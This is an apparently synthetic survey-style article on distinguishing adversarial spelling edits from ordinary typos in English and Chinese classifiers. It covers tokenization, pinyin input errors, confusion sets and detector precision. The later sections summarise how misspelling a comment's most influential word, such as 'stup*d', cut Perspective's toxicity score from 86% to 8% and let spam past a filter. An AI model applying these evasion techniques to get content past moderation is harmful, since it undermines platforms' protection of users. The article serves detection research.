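# Telling adversarial edits from ordinary spelling errors in English and Chinese text classification

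## Adversarial edits, spelling errors and deliberate harmless spellings

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each incoming email as spam or ordinary mail, and a moderation system on a social network labels comments as insulting or acceptable. Developers usually build a classifier by giving a statistical model thousands of texts that people have labelled and adjusting the model until its labels match theirs. The model then labels new texts.

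People have long changed the spelling of words to get unwanted text past a classifier. A reader recognizes "cl0sed", with a zero for the "o", almost as quickly as "closed". In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a survey of research on misspelled text, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) cite spam emails full of such look-alike characters. But most misspelled text comes from people who hit the wrong key or stretched a word for fun. A platform that wants to stop spammers without deleting everyone else's messages has to tell these writers apart, even though they sometimes type exactly the same thing.

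### What a changed spelling does to a classifier's input

Most current language models process text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a component called a tokenizer, rather than as individual letters. Each token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary has a number that identifies a vector, a list of values the model has learned for that token. The model calculates with these vectors. Frequent words tend to have their own token, while rare strings are split into fragments. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "doctor" is a single token, but the typo "doctro" is split into "doct" and "ro", so the input no longer includes the vector the model learned for "doctor". In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer.

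A spelling error can mislead a model even when it doesn't break a word into fragments. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the sentence "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models got it wrong, although both words exist as whole tokens. Most Chinese errors are similar. *CSRP* (2026), a paper on correcting Chinese text, gives the example 我今天吃了一个平果 ("I ate an apple today"), where 平 ("flat") replaces the first character of 苹果 ("apple"). The model receives the wrong character, but it is a common one with a well-learned vector.

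How much a typo affects classification depends greatly on which word contains it. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, on judging whether sentences were positive or negative. One typo in the word with the most influence on the model's output cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in the least influential word left accuracy at 91.7%, and one in a random word left it at about 86%. Attackers have good reason to target label-critical words, which are words on which the correct classification depends, such as the insult in an insulting message. BERT is now an old model, and Sperduti and Moreo report that some commercial models resist misspellings well. Increasing a model's size seems to help little by itself. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the same design at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the models lost an average of 26%,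 26% and 22% of their accuracy, respectively, when the text was altered.

### Three reasons for a non-standard spelling

An adversarial edit is a deliberate change to the written form of a text, intended to make a classifier err while a human reader still understands the text. In English, someone might write "idi0t" for "idiot" to get an insult past a filter. In Chinese, an advertiser who wants strangers to get in touch might write 薇信 for 微信, the messaging service WeChat. The new first character names a plant, but it is also pronounced wēi, and a Chinese reader understands the message at once. This is a homophone substitution, in which one character replaces another with the same or nearly the same sound.

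An ordinary spelling error is an unintended wrong letter, word or character. The cause may be a slip of the hand, a gap in knowledge or the writer's typing software. "Doctro" is such an error. So is the 在 in 他在也不想见到她了 (intended to mean "he never wants to see her again"), another example from *CSRP*. The writer meant to type 再, which is also pronounced zài.

The remaining class, deliberate harmless spelling, covers non-standard forms that a writer chooses for emphasis, humour, dialect or group identity, without aiming to mislead a classifier. Examples include "wow" with ten o's and the Chinese internet joke of writing 杯具 ("cups") for 悲剧 ("tragedy"), both pronounced bēijù. Sperduti and Moreo note that sociolinguists dislike the word "misspelling" for such forms because it implies that the writer is at fault for missing a norm they may not have wanted to follow.

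An edit is adversarial if it aims to mislead a program, whether or not the message does any harm. A person who respells a banned word to discuss a legitimate subject has still made an adversarial edit, so a detector of adversarial edits is not a detector of abuse. Respelling an offensive word doesn't prove evasion either, because writers may alter the same words as an evader for other reasons. *Misspelling Semantics in Thai* (Nakwijit and Purver, 2022) reports that writers on Thai social media lengthen the vowel of a rude word, apparently to soften it.

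The same string can also belong to different classes depending on how it was produced. On an English keyboard the zero sits just above the letter o, so "idi0t" may be a typing error. It may also come from software that reads text from images, which regularly confuses the two characters.

### Natural, synthetic and hybrid errors

Researchers sort misspellings by origin as well as by intent, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2018, Belinkov and Bisk tested translation systems on misspelled input, separating natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program produces by rule. Sperduti and Moreo add hybrid misspellings, which a program creates by taking real mistakes from a record of corrections, such as Wikipedia's edit history, and inserting them into clean sentences. Most errors in the available datasets are synthetic because real ones are sparse and laborious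 to collect.

Knowing whether a person or a program produced a misspelling is not enough to tell whether it is adversarial. An advertiser who types 薇信 for 微信 (WeChat) by hand produces a natural adversarial edit. A program that tries respellings until a classifier changes its label produces a synthetic one. A script that drops random letters to imitate hurried typists also produces synthetic errors, but these represent innocent mistakes.

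Sperduti and Moreo hold that there is no clear boundary between natural and synthetic misspellings, since "any misspelling generated synthetically could plausibly occur naturally". For example, either a script or a hurried patient could produce "doctro". In the journal version of their survey, *Misspellings in natural language processing* (2026), they explain more precisely that the difference lies in how the word came about, not in its form.

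I would apply this argument only to single words, because large collections of natural and synthetic errors do differ, on evidence that Sperduti and Moreo themselves collect. Ravichander and colleagues asked people to retype questions without being able to correct themselves, and found that synthetic errors harmed question-answering systems slightly more on average than the human ones did. Agarwal and colleagues studied emails, text messages and call-centre logs, where people keep repeating their own mistakes and abbreviations, and the classifiers they tested were less affected by this than by artificial noise. If all of a detector's training examples of attacks come from a program and all its innocent examples come from people, it can score well by recognising patterns specific to the program, and then fail on edits that a spammer types by hand.

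### Edit operations and edit distance

Most changes to an alphabetic word insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a study of how language models handle words split into several tokens, shows how such changes break up "development", which is a single token when spelled correctly. Inserting an f gives "develfopment", which is split into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". Deleting the p gives the tokens "de", "vel" and "oment", and swapping the o and p gives "de", "vel", "p" and "oment".

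Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For example, the first four letters of "doctor" and "doctro" match, so only "or" has to be changed into "ro". Each cell in the table below shows how to turn the letters at the left of its row into the letters at the top of its column with the fewest edits.

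| | (nothing) | r | ro |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| or | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first row and column contain only counts of insertions and deletions. Every other cell is the smallest of three sums: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the letters for the current row and column differ (a replacement) or plus 0 if they match. For the bottom right cell, all three sums are 1 + 1, so the distance is 2. A common variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts a swap of two adjacent letters as one operation and gives 1.

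Edit distance measures how much a spelling has changed, not why. The adversarial edit "idi0t" is one replacement away from "idiot", and the spelling error "weak" is also one replacement away from "week". The "wow" with ten o's is harmless, even though it is nine insertions away from the standard form.

### What differs in Chinese

Chinese is written in characters, so there are no letters to drop or double. Most characters stand for a syllable with a meaning, and no spaces separate the words. *Chinese Spelling Correction*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines the task so that the faulty and correct sentences have the same length, which means that errors are replacements, never additions or omissions. The wrong character is normally a genuine one, so detecting it requires looking at the neighbouring characters rather than checking each character in a dictionary.

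Many of these errors come from typing. Writers commonly type pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, then choose from characters with that pronunciation offered by a program called an input method editor. They usually leave out the tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish otherwise identical syllables, so typing "zhong" brings up both 忠 (zhōng, "loyal") and 仲 (zhòng, "second"), and it is easy to pick the wrong one. According to *GUIDE* (2026), a paper on correcting search queries, sound-alike confusions from pinyin input make up most query typos on content platforms.

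Ordinary edit distance is of little use here, because replacing 忠 with 仲 counts as one edit, the same as replacing it with any unrelated character. *DISC* (2024), a method for Chinese spelling checks, instead measures the distance between the characters' pinyin, which is 0 for this pair because both are read "zhong". If a character has several readings, the method compares every combination and uses the smallest distance.

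Shape is the other source of confusion. Complex characters usually consist of simpler parts. For example, 苹 is 平 with the grass component on top. *CSRP* classifies 平果, a misspelling of 苹果 ("apple"), as a visual error, but 平 and 苹 are both pronounced píng, so the error could equally have come from typing by pronunciation. *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024) measures shape partly with the four-corner code, a dictionary index that gives a digit to each corner of a character. The method gives 机 ("machine") and 仇 ("hatred") a similarity of 0.5, just above its threshold of 0.45. Researchers often store such pairs in a confusion set, which lists the characters that people easily mistake for each character by sound or shape. Liu and colleagues warn that these lists have limited coverage.

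An evader can also split a character into its parts. 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, and 力口 still looks like 加 to a reader. This is a shape substitution, which replaces a letter or character with its visible parts or with a symbol that looks like it. Splitting 加 makes the sentence one character longer, so it falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition of an error, and a corrector that can only replace one character with another cannot repair it. The split is also unlikely to be a typing slip, because the pinyin for 加 is "jia" and the pinyin for 力口 is "li kou".

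Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, gives every character a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". Unicode (2026) publishes a technical standard with mechanisms for detecting the security problems this causes. These characters can also end up in a text for many innocent reasons. Altıntaş and colleagues list copying between systems and encoding errors alongside malicious input. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a text in simplified Chinese that has 涼, which is correct in traditional Chinese and in Japanese, instead of 凉 ("cool").

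The size of the drop in a model's accuracy also doesn't show whether a spelling change was malicious. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, which used multiple-choice questions rather than moderation tasks, look-alike letters in English lowered the models' accuracy by 11% on average. Traditional characters also lowered it by 11%. Writing the Chinese questions in pinyin, which many people use for convenience, lowered it by 60%.

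### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 messages with unusual spellings, of which 100 contain adversarial edits. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial edit | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent spelling | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of adversarial messages that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are adversarial, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. The base rate is the share of all examined messages that are adversarial, here 1%.

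Even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, more than two thirds of the flagged messages are innocent, because innocent messages are so much more common than attacks. Recall and precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary texts are therefore a poor guide to precision on a real platform. The real base rate of attacks is hard to find. Sperduti and Moreo note that there are no agreed figures even for how often people misspell words, because the rate depends on the kind of text and on what counts as a misspelling.

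### Inferring intent

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which messages are adversarial. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks, says the fundamental challenge of the field is separating malicious edits from natural variation in language. The string does not record the writer's intent, so a detector, or a person labelling data for one, can only infer it.

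Readers have difficulty judging whether a misspelling is intentional. Nakwijit and Purver had five native speakers label the misspellings in 3,000 Thai sentences as intentional or unintentional, with three people on each sentence. A misspelling counted as intentional if it added meaning or emotion, changed the effort of typing, or was not a common mistake. The annotators reached only moderate agreement. Van der Goot, van Noord and van Noord, in *A Taxonomy for In-depth Evaluation of Normalization for User Generated Content*, report near-perfect agreement on categories of non-standard spelling, perhaps because many of these categories describe the visible form of a word, which a reader can check. Even high agreement about intent would not show that the labels are correct, because the readers could all be wrong about what the writer intended.

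*A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (2023) goes further and argues that it "seems nearly impossible to distinguish intentional errors automatically", because strict rules can hardly capture intention. That is probably right about rules, but statistical evidence may help. *Do Word Embeddings Capture Spelling Variation?* (Nguyen and Grieve, 2020) compares the vectors that models learn for standard and non-standard spellings from the words around them. Its results suggest a link between how intentional a spelling is and how far its vector is from the standard form's. Sperduti and Moreo explain this by usage, since writers put "goooood" where they want to stress a feeling, while slips can occur anywhere.

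Regular usage of this kind can show that a spelling is deliberate, but a popular joke and a popular way around a filter may both be regular. A detector needs evidence from the rest of the message to separate the two. The zero in "idi0t" is weak evidence in a comment with five other typos, but stronger if every other word is correct and the writer has typed the letter o correctly throughout.

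## How people misspell typed English and Chinese

An odd spelling is evidence of an attack only if ordinary writers rarely produce it. Researchers have collected ordinary writers' mistakes from software projects, school essays, social media and records of people's keystrokes. Each collection has its own bias. The most widely used Chinese collections, for example, consist of students' essays, whose errors differ from those people make when typing posts on a phone or computer.

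### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Sperduti and Moreo cite the linguists Richards and Schmidt, who distinguish errors, which come from a lack of knowledge, from mistakes, which come from causes such as fatigue or carelessness. Someone who types "doctro" almost certainly knows how to spell "doctor" and pressed two keys in the wrong order. But the programmer who wrote the comment "Complain if any thread trys to lock" probably made an error, because "trys" follows the rule that gives "plays", and the writer may not have known that "try" is different. Hagiwara and Mita (2019) give this example in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, along with "it's" for "its". The two words sound the same, so saying them aloud doesn't help a writer choose.

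A writer who doesn't know how to spell a word is likely to repeat the error, but people seldom make the same typing slip twice in the same word. A repeated misspelling is therefore some evidence against a slip, though someone who respells a banned word to evade detection may repeat the respelling too.

Many typing errors come from hitting a key near the intended one, such as i or p instead of o. Grudin (1983) compiled tables of the keys that typists hit in place of the intended ones. One table covers a large body of text copied by experts, and another covers a practice exercise by about 70 high school beginners. These tables leave out the surrounding letters, which usually reveal the cause of an error. For instance, a typist who wrote "nww" for "new" may have hit the w next to the e, or may have pressed the final w too early.

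Errors also vary with typing skill. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers, found that faster typists generally make fewer errors and that slower typists are especially prone to substituting wrong letters. An evader who writes "idi0t" also substitutes one character, so a slow typist's ordinary errors may look more like an evader's edits than a fast typist's do.

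Many slips never reach a classifier because the writer notices and fixes them. Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?*, recorded people's keystrokes and compared the errors people fixed while typing with the errors they left in. They found a clear difference between the two sets of errors, and further differences between languages. Error counts from keystroke logs are therefore a poor substitute for counts from finished text, which is all a spam filter receives.

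### Errors that survive in English text

Hagiwara and Mita collected their errors from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They searched for changes whose description contained the word "typo" and kept those in human languages. This left 353,055 lines, each paired with its corrected version, of which 339,430 were in English. Programmers often review each other's changes on GitHub, so most of the corrections are probably sound.

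In a small sample of English corrections that fluent speakers had checked, 39.4% fixed a misspelled word, 11.2% fixed punctuation, and many of the rest fixed grammar. Across the whole English collection, six of the ten most frequent changes add a missing letter (s, e, r, t, i or n), two remove an extra s or e, and two add or remove a space. Leaving out a letter therefore seems to be more common than adding one, although some of the missing s's are surely grammatical errors, such as a plural without its ending.

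The ten include no replaced letters, but replacements may still be common overall. There are 650 ways to replace one letter with another and only 26 ways to leave one out, so each particular replacement can be rare.

Hagiwara and Mita do not report where in a word the errors fall, but research on reading gives a reason to expect them in the middle. Sperduti and Moreo note that people can accurately read words whose inner letters are scrambled. A writer checking a text may therefore overlook "docotr" more easily than "odctor". Someone who wants to evade a classifier but still be understood by readers also has a reason to leave a word's first and last letters alone. The position of an error may therefore do little to distinguish adversarial edits from ordinary misspellings.

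Counting errors also requires knowing which word the writer meant. Tachibana and Komachi (2016), in *Analysis of English Spelling Errors in a Word-Typing Game*, point out that the intended word is often unclear when researchers use edit distance to collect errors from services such as Twitter. "Thnk", for example, is one letter away from both "think" and "thank". A typing game avoids this problem because the target word is known, but a player copying single words may not make the same errors as someone composing a message.

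### How a pinyin input method produces the wrong word

*Chinese Spelling Error Detection Using a Fusion Lattice LSTM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) states that the most frequent errors in English are strings not found in any dictionary. A Chinese typist cannot produce a nonexistent character by pressing the wrong key, because the input method offers only characters it has stored.

Suppose a journalist wants to write 持续报道 ("continue to report") and has already entered 持续. She types "baodao" without tones. The input method finds matching words, including 报道 ("report") and 报到 ("check in"), both pronounced bàodào. It ranks them using the text she has already entered and shows them in a numbered list. The space bar usually accepts the first word, and a number key chooses another. If 报到 comes first and she doesn't look, or if she presses the wrong number, she enters a correctly written but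 wrong word. *CSCD-NS* (Hu, Meng and Zhou, 2022) reports this exact error in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform.

Input methods also correct some errors. If the journalist types "baodoa", the software can often infer the intended pinyin from context, so her typo never appears in the message.

To imitate these errors, Hu and colleagues wrote a program that replaces a word in a correct sentence. It gives Google's input method the text before that word, along with the word's pinyin or a slightly altered version of it. If the original word is the first candidate, the program takes the second or third instead. Otherwise it takes the first. Some replacements make sense, so the program keeps the new sentence only if a language model assigns it a sufficiently lower probability than the original. For example, the program replaced 适中 (shìzhōng, "moderate") with 始终 (shǐzhōng, "always").

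They then trained correction models on artificial errors alone and tested them on real errors from Weibo, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. A BERT model reached 46.7 when its training errors came from the input method, 42.2 when they came from speech recognition, and only 19.6 when they came from a confusion set. This supports the view that the candidate list, rather than similarity between characters alone, shapes what native typists get wrong.

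A detector can also use the candidate list to check whether an input method would be likely to offer a misspelling, which is a better test than whether two characters sound alike. Hu and colleagues discuss 错勿, an error for 错误 ("mistake") from a student's essay. Both are pronounced cuòwù, but 错勿 is not a word, and the researchers argue that an input method would hardly offer it in that sentence. The same applies to 薇信 for 微信 (WeChat). Anyone who types "weixin" will normally see 微信 first, and getting 薇 takes extra effort unless the software has learned the odd form from earlier use. However, native typists do sometimes produce non-words, such as 由之可见 for the set phrase 由此可见 ("it can be seen from this") in one Weibo post.

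### Sound and shape in the Chinese collections

Chinese spelling correction became a standard research task through competitions that SIGHAN, a research group for Chinese language processing, held in 2013, 2014 and 2015. A system has to find the wrong characters in a sentence and supply the right ones. Researchers usually score detection and correction separately, and under the strict sentence-level measure a system gets no credit for finding only one of two errors in a sentence. The table compares the SIGHAN datasets with CSCD-NS, the Weibo collection by Hu and colleagues.

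| | SIGHAN 2013 | SIGHAN 2014 | SIGHAN 2015 | CSCD-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | native-speaking students | foreign learners | foreign learners | native speakers |
| Text | essays | essays | essays | Weibo posts |
| Sentences | 1,700 | 4,499 | 3,439 | 40,000 |
| Sentences with errors | 77% | 86% | 82% | 46% |
| Errors per faulty sentence | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The 46% for Weibo is far above the real rate because Hu and colleagues deliberately looked for faulty sentences. Their procedure still allows a rough estimate of the real rate. They started with more than 8 million sentences, and a detection model set aside 91.2% of them as correct. In a check of 2,000 of these, 99.2% were correct. The estimated share of faulty sentences is therefore 0.088 × 0.46 + 0.912 × 0.008, or about 0.048 (one sentence in 21). The true figure could be somewhat different because the annotators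 discarded ambiguous sentences and those with complex grammatical errors. Some of the posts are also news summaries, whose writers may take more care than people chatting with friends.

Over 97% of the Weibo errors have the same pinyin as the correct character or differ from it by one letter. Hu and colleagues did not classify errors by shape, but at most the 2.2% that differ by more than one letter can be due to shape without any close similarity in sound. Some of these may still involve sound, since 之 (zhī) and 此 (cǐ) count as dissimilar. Errors with identical pronunciation are also the largest group in each of the SIGHAN sets. Errors with dissimilar pronunciation are the smallest, though they make up a larger share than on Weibo.

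Shape appears far more important in an earlier study, *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Simplified Chinese Words* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2010). Of 621 incorrect words that people had reported on the internet, 83% involved similar sounds and 48% similar shapes. These total 131%, so at least 31% of the words involved both, and at most 17% involved shape without sound. The overlap exists because characters that share a part, like 平 and 苹, often share a pronunciation. People may be more likely to report errors that amuse or annoy them, so the 621 words are probably not a fair sample of everyday typing.

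Experiments with correction models show the same overlap. *Read, Listen, and See* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that uses a character's context, pinyin and image. Removing the pinyin lowered the model's average correction F1 on the three SIGHAN test sets from 76.7 to 75.4, and removing the images lowered it to 75.7. Pinyin and images can each partly make up for the loss of the other.

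Native typists' errors are also harder to spot. In 49.4% of the Weibo errors, the wrong word is a valid word, such as 不在 ("not at") for 不再 ("no longer"), compared with an average of 23.3% in the SIGHAN sets. Among errors pronounced the same as the intended word, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4, by now an old model, had a correction F1 of 61 when the error formed a valid word of more than one character and 71 otherwise.

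### Malformed characters and wrong but real ones

Chinese has separate names for two kinds of wrong character. In a 错字 (cuòzì), the writer has left out a stroke or combined the wrong parts, so the result is not a real character. A 别字 (biézì) is a real character used instead of the correct one, such as 象 ("elephant") for 像 ("like").

Malformed characters and real but wrong ones (别字) are both common in handwriting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Writing Assistance*, collected photographs of essays from 389 middle-school students. In the 10,072 sentences they kept, annotators found 6,349 malformed characters and 5,670 别字. A malformed character has no number in Unicode, so an ordinary keyboard cannot produce it, and every wrong character in typed text is therefore a 别字.

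A detector could therefore treat a replacement as suspicious if it looks like the right character but sounds different. Typists who choose characters by sound have little opportunity to confuse two that merely look alike, such as 未 (wèi, "not yet") and 末 (mò, "end"). The 2.2% from Weibo supports this rule for native speakers who type in pinyin, but other ways of entering text can produce the same errors without an attack.

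Handwriting recognition is the most obvious exception. When someone draws a character on a phone, the software looks for stored characters of a similar shape. Scanning works in a similar way and can add many errors. Li and colleagues trained a recogniser on their photographs and tested it on 79,141 correctly written characters. It read 94.4% correctly and misread or failed to read the other 4,400 or so, more than twice the 2,011 characters that the students had got wrong in the same test set. It also marked only 20.9% of the malformed characters as malformed, and read one of the others as 陆, a real character with similar strokes. Printed pages are much easier to read than teenagers' handwriting, so scans of printed text should contain fewer errors, but of the same kind. A recogniser may even split 加 into two characters, 力口, if its parts are written far apart.

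Some input methods also work by shape. Cangjie, which is common in Hong Kong and Taiwan, assigns letters to parts of characters, so characters with similar shapes tend to have similar codes. Liu, Lai and colleagues used an extended version of these codes to find look-alike characters automatically. In Cangjie, 未 is JD and 末 is DJ. A typist who presses the two keys in the wrong order, as in typing "doctro" for "doctor", produces a look-alike with a completely different pronunciation. It is unclear how often this happens, because Hu and colleagues do not say which input method each Weibo writer used. In their survey of Chinese spelling correction, Liu and colleagues describe AlipaySEQ, a collection of mobile search queries that covers errors from a range of input methods.

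Even pinyin typists can enter a word that sounds unrelated to the one they intended. Hu and colleagues mention that many phone users prefer a keypad with several letters on each key. On such a keypad, "xiang" and "zhang" are both 94264, so someone who wants 想 (xiǎng, "want") may get 张 (zhāng, a surname). Because the two spellings differ by two letters, Hu and colleagues' method would count the error as dissimilar in sound. Other typists enter only the first letter of each syllable, such as "wm" for 我们 ("we"), which also fits 外卖 ("takeaway food").

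Mixed simplified and traditional forms are easier to handle. 凉 and its traditional form 涼 ("cool") look alike but also sound the same, so a rule that requires a different sound would not apply to them. Converting between the scripts can add or erase errors, however. Simplified Chinese uses 后 for both 後 ("after") and 后 ("empress"), so a program that converts a message into traditional characters may choose the wrong one and introduce an error the writer never made. The SIGHAN sets are in traditional characters, and researchers such as Xu and colleagues convert them to simplified ones before testing, which erases any case where a student confused 後 and 后.

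Native typists therefore rarely make look-alike errors with a different sound, but such an error does not prove intent. At the rates estimated from Weibo, a million sentences would contain roughly 1,100 innocent errors with dissimilar pronunciation. If evaders made 100 shape substitutions in those sentences and a detector flagged every error of this kind, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Knowing that a message came from a scan or a Cangjie keyboard would help, but a moderation system may have only the text.

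### How confusion sets work and where they fail

Many correction systems get their candidates from a confusion set. In *A Frustratingly Easy Plug-and-Play Detection-and-Reasoning Module for Chinese Spelling Check*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023) built theirs by listing, for each character, the characters with similar pinyin and, separately, the characters with similar strokes. They also used the lists published by the organisers of the 2013 SIGHAN competition. Many characters belong to both the sound list and the shape list, so Huang and colleagues label an error as one of sound whenever the sound list contains the right character, even if the shapes are also similar. Statistics that follow this convention will understate the role of shape.

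Wang and colleagues describe how earlier systems used a confusion set, with the example 晚上交洁的月光, a phrase about moonlight in which the writer meant 皎洁 (jiǎojié, "bright"). Such a system first divides the sentence into words. 交洁 is not in its dictionary, so it leaves 交 and 洁 as single characters and treats them as possible errors. It looks up 交 in the confusion set, finds 皎, 叫, 焦 and others, and tries each one in the sentence. A language model scores the results. If the version with 皎 scores higher than the original, the system reports an error and proposes 皎.

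This only works if the right character is in the set. Xu and colleagues found that 16% of the pairs of wrong and right characters in the SIGHAN 2015 test set were missing from the predefined sets. One was 流 for 旅, in a sentence where a learner wrote 流行 ("popular") for 旅行 ("travel"). Another was 跟 (gēn, "with") for 很 (hěn, "very"); the two characters rhyme and share a right-hand part. SpellGCN, which relies on a confusion set, corrected 82.5% of the errors within the sets and 64.6% of those outside them. The model by Xu and colleagues, which compares sounds and images directly, corrected 85.8% and 73.5%. A smaller gap remained, perhaps because some of the missing pairs are hard for other reasons. The learner who wrote 流行, for example, may have mixed up two words rather than two sounds.

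Pairs missing from a confusion set are a greater problem for a detector of adversarial edits than for a spell checker. A spell checker that lacks a pair fails to fix an error, but a detector that treats every pair outside the set as deliberate will label some honest mistakes as adversarial. A pair's presence in the set is also weak evidence that an edit was accidental. 微 and 薇 sound the same and look alike, so a good confusion set should contain both, but an advertiser may swap them on purpose. Confusion sets also ignore context. One set changed 完善 ("perfect") to 碗善, which begins with the character for "bowl", an error that Hu and colleagues consider unlike real typing.

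### Second-language writers and dialect speakers

People writing in a second language make more grammatical errors, and misspellings make up a smaller share of their errors. Hagiwara and Mita cite three grammar-correction datasets, consisting largely of learners' English, in which 9% to 13% of errors are misspellings. The share was 39.4% in their own GitHub sample, but they searched for the word "typo", which must have raised it. A detector that compares a misspelled insult with the rest of the message should therefore count grammatical errors as well as other typos.

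In Chinese, the two later SIGHAN sets consist of foreign learners' essays, and their faulty sentences contain more errors on average than those of native writers on Weibo. These essays should not be used to represent all inexperienced writers, because Hu and colleagues use "learners" for both foreigners and native-speaking teenagers. A detector whose only examples of ordinary errors came from native typists would be most likely to flag the non-words common in the SIGHAN essays. It could well have an acceptable false-positive rate overall but a much higher one for learners.

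Dialect affects which sounds a writer confuses. Many Mandarin speakers in southern China and Taiwan do not clearly distinguish pairs such as "shen" and "sheng" or "yin" and "ying". *Chinese spelling bakeoff* (Lee, 2014), a message to a mailing list for linguists, gives 一身 (yīshēn, "the whole body") written for 一生 (yīshēng, "a lifetime") as a real error. The Weibo collection contains 因 (yīn) written for 应 (yīng). Accent is a plausible cause of both, though neither source identifies the writer's dialect. Some input methods have a setting that treats such sounds as equal, which helps these typists find the right word but also gives them more wrong candidates.

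These collections don't give error rates by dialect, so they can't be used to check directly whether a detector treats dialect speakers fairly. A detector that accepts only exact homophones as likely typing errors will treat 因 for 应 as unexplained, and speakers who merge the two sounds will trigger it more often than others. Allowing the pinyin to differ by one letter covers this pair, and some homophone lists link characters that sound alike in certain dialects. Either change also gives an evader more substitutions that look like honest mistakes.

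## Misspelled keywords and a trained detector in English

Ordinary writers misspell all kinds of words, but someone trying to get an insult past a filter has a reason to misspell the insult itself. In 2019, two research groups built defences for English text against such edits. One restored misspelled keywords using the surrounding words, and the other trained a model to find altered words. Both used classifiers that are now old, but their results still show how easily a search for deliberate edits flags words that nobody changed on purpose.

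### Choosing the word to misspell

In *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) made three assumptions about malicious misspellings. First, the writer alters the sensitive keywords a filter relies on. Second, the altered word stays within a small edit distance of the original, so people can still read it. Third, the altered word is often equally close to several real words, so only the context shows which one the writer meant. For example, "stupd" is one edit away from both "stupid" and "stud".

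They had no collection of misspellings known to be malicious, so they wrote a program to produce some. The program inserted, removed or replaced a random character in a keyword, or swapped two neighbouring characters, staying within two edits of the original. Their examples include "idio.t", "stupd", "chanse" for "chance" and "moeny" for "money".

The first target was Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem to readers. Gong and colleagues defined the most toxic word in each comment as the one whose removal lowered the score the most. They left out comments in which this word had one or two letters, appeared fewer than 100 times in the dataset, or was a function word such as "must". In the remaining comments, the program misspelled only this word.

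Perspective scored the sentence "My thoughts are that people should stop being stupid" at 86% for toxicity. With "stup\*d" in place of "stupid", the score fell to 8%. This is an extreme case, since across the 2,380 comments that originally scored above 50%, the misspellings lowered the predicted toxicity by 32%.

The second target was a simple spam filter that counted how often each of 2,500 common words appeared in an email. Misspelled words were not on that list, so the filter did not count them. Gong and colleagues misspelled the words most typical of spam, this time with no limit on the number per email, and the filter's accuracy fell from 98% to 72%. Half of the 260 test emails were spam and only the spam was altered, so the 26-point drop means roughly half of the spam got through.

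### What the position of a misspelling can prove

"Moeny" and "stupd" could both be typing slips. The program sometimes inserted symbols that are hard to type by accident, such as the asterisk in "stu\*pid", but otherwise it used the same four operations that produce ordinary typos. Those edits can be identified as malicious only by their placement, because the program always altered the most influential word, while a careless typist does so only occasionally.

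A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly a misspelling of a message's most influential word suggests an adversarial edit. Suppose 10,000 messages have 20 words each, one of them misspelled, and 100 of the messages come from evaders who always misspell the most influential word. If innocent typos are spread evenly across a message, one in 20 will fall on that word, which is 495 of the 9,900 innocent messages. A detector that flags every misspelling of the most influential word will then flag 595 messages, of which 17% are adversarial, compared with 1% if it flagged every misspelling. In five-word messages, innocent typos fall on that word 1,980 times, and the share of correct flags drops to about 5%. The position of a misspelling is therefore weak evidence in short insults, where almost every word matters.

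Accidental typos may also go uncorrected more often in informative words. *Adv-BERT* reports that people recognise typos more easily in frequent words that carry little information, so a writer who rereads a message might correct "teh" and overlook "disapointing".

An accidental typo in a key word can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026) swapped letters in maths problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the part needed for the answer lowered the accuracy of four language models by 21.0 percentage points. Swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. This agrees with the older finding that the position of a typo matters more than its presence, although the test used maths problems rather than comments.

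Placement is also hard to use in a detector. Gong and colleagues found the most toxic word in the original comment, which a detector doesn't have. In the altered version, Perspective's score is already down to 8%, so removing "stup\*d" can lower it by at most 8 points, and the word no longer looks important. The detector has to predict that the word is "stupid" before it can measure the word's influence. The same is true of Chinese words that are critical to the label, such as a respelled 微信 (WeChat) in an advertisement.

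### Restoring a keyword from its context

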